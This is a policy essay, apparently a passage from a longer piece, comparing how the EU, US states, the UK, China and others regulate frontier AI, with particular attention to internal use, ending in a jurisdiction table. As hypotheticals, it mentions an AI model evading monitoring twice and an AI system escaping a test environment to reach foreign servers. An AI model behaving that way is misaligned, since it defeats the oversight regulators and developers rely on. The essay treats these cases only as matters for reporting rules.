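*Guardrails for growth*, a report by a committee of British MPs, came with a call for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, that year. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to it. The committee has good reason to want a treaty, since most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies that are hard to regulate under British law.

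A call for evidence is a very early step, and there is no draft text to judge. If negotiators begin from the Council of Europe's treaty, they should examine its research clause most closely. States agree to exclude research because it sounds harmless and because each wants no interference in its own laboratories. In frontier AI, excluding research without mentioning internal use may also exclude most of the dangerous work.

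### Why the approaches differ

Each government mostly extended a kind of law it already had. The EU's power to pass the AI Act comes largely from its authority over a single market, so the Act resembles the rules for machines and toys, which apply when those products are sold. Product law gives the EU penalties and a regulator that can demand changes, but the EU has to interpret words such as "supply" and "market" broadly to cover a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

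California adopted SB 53, which relies on disclosure, after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The legislature can tighten the rules once it has seen what companies disclose, but until then the state gives up the ability to step in. If a company reported that its new model had evaded monitoring twice, the California Office of Emergency Services could not use SB 53 to make it change anything.

China's approach grew out of research ethics. Ethics committees can reject a project before the company has spent much money on it, but they have no model to examine at that point, and the company appoints them. Britain and, so far, the US federal government rely on voluntary testing, which lets skilled officials examine models early without waiting years for legislation. However, this testing requires the company's consent, and companies are most likely to refuse when the results would embarrass them.

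Economic worries explain much of the remaining difference between national approaches. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, 2026, one speaker said that the United States fears falling behind China, while the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The same speaker noted that private companies develop AI, whereas governments developed early nuclear technology. Governments could set rules for the laboratories they owned, as an employer does, but they now have to impose costs on companies they also want to attract. Laws in Japan and South Korea reflect this tension by both promoting and regulating the industry.

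### Common rules or national variety

The case for common international rules is stronger for the internal use of AI models than for most technology. A company that sells a model in France has to follow French and EU law wherever its engineers work, because its customers are there. Internal use involves no customers, so the company could use the model to develop a successor in a data centre in a country with no rules, keep the output away from its European staff, and bring the successor to market afterwards. Moving a whole company is expensive, but a developer that already rents computers in several countries only has to choose where to run the work.

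An AI system that escapes during a test in one country can reach servers in another within minutes, and each government may apply a different definition and deadline to the same incident. Companies also object to the paperwork. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The companies' complaint is fair where three governments want the same facts in three formats, but it is a weaker reason to cancel duties that no other government imposes.

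The case for varied rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the American states as laboratories for different approaches. It finds partial consensus on frontier rules but disagreement over definitions and scope, which determine whether a law covers six weeks of internal use.

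The compute threshold shows what can go wrong when governments agree too early. California, New York, South Korea and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all chose 10²⁶ operations. The EU chose a lower threshold, so it can still regulate strong models trained with less compute than that. If every government had signed a treaty setting the threshold at 10²⁶, correcting the mistake would have taken years.

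A common minimum standard would keep most of the benefits of both national and international approaches. Governments could agree to count internal use of a model as use, to require developers to report any model that escapes its test environment even if nobody is hurt, and to share those reports with one another. They could also accept each other's test results when the tester is independent. Beyond that minimum, one country could try waiting periods and another could try resident inspectors, and both could publish their findings.

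The same reasoning applies inside the United States. A federal law that set a minimum would be clearly better than the present gap, but one that also cancelled the state rules would be risky because it would rely on reviewers who do not exist yet. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have at least a year after enactment before its framework was due. If the override took effect at once, a company could complete the imaginary project eight times with neither the state's summaries nor a federal framework in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any override to be narrow and conditional. Congress could meet much of that concern by keeping state duties in force until licensed reviewers were at work.

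The table shows how the imaginary company would fare in each place as of December 2026. It includes only penalties from laws written for AI. General laws on hacking or data protection could add others.

| Where | Do the rules reach the six weeks? | Who reviews | Who can stop the work | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, because the model later goes on sale | The company, whose reasoning the AI Office can challenge | The company; the AI Office's power before release is unsettled | Up to 3% of turnover, here $300 million |
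| California | Yes, if internal use is extensive | The company, which sends summaries to Cal OES | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, in similar terms | The company, which reports to a new state office | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal law | No | Government testers, if the company agrees | The company | None |
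| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) | Yes | A licensed reviewer that the company hires | The Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| United Kingdom | No | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | The company | None |
| Japan | Yes, but with no enforceable safety duties | The government, if it chooses to study a case | The company | None, apart from bad publicity |
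| South Korea | Probably, because the company already sells AI | The company, which sends results to the science ministry | The ministry, by ordering a breach to stop | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China | Yes, if the project needs ethics review | An ethics committee, with outside experts for listed projects | The committee | Depends on other laws |
| Council of Europe convention | Arguably, because staff already use the model | Each state that ratifies | Each state, under its own law | Depends on national law |
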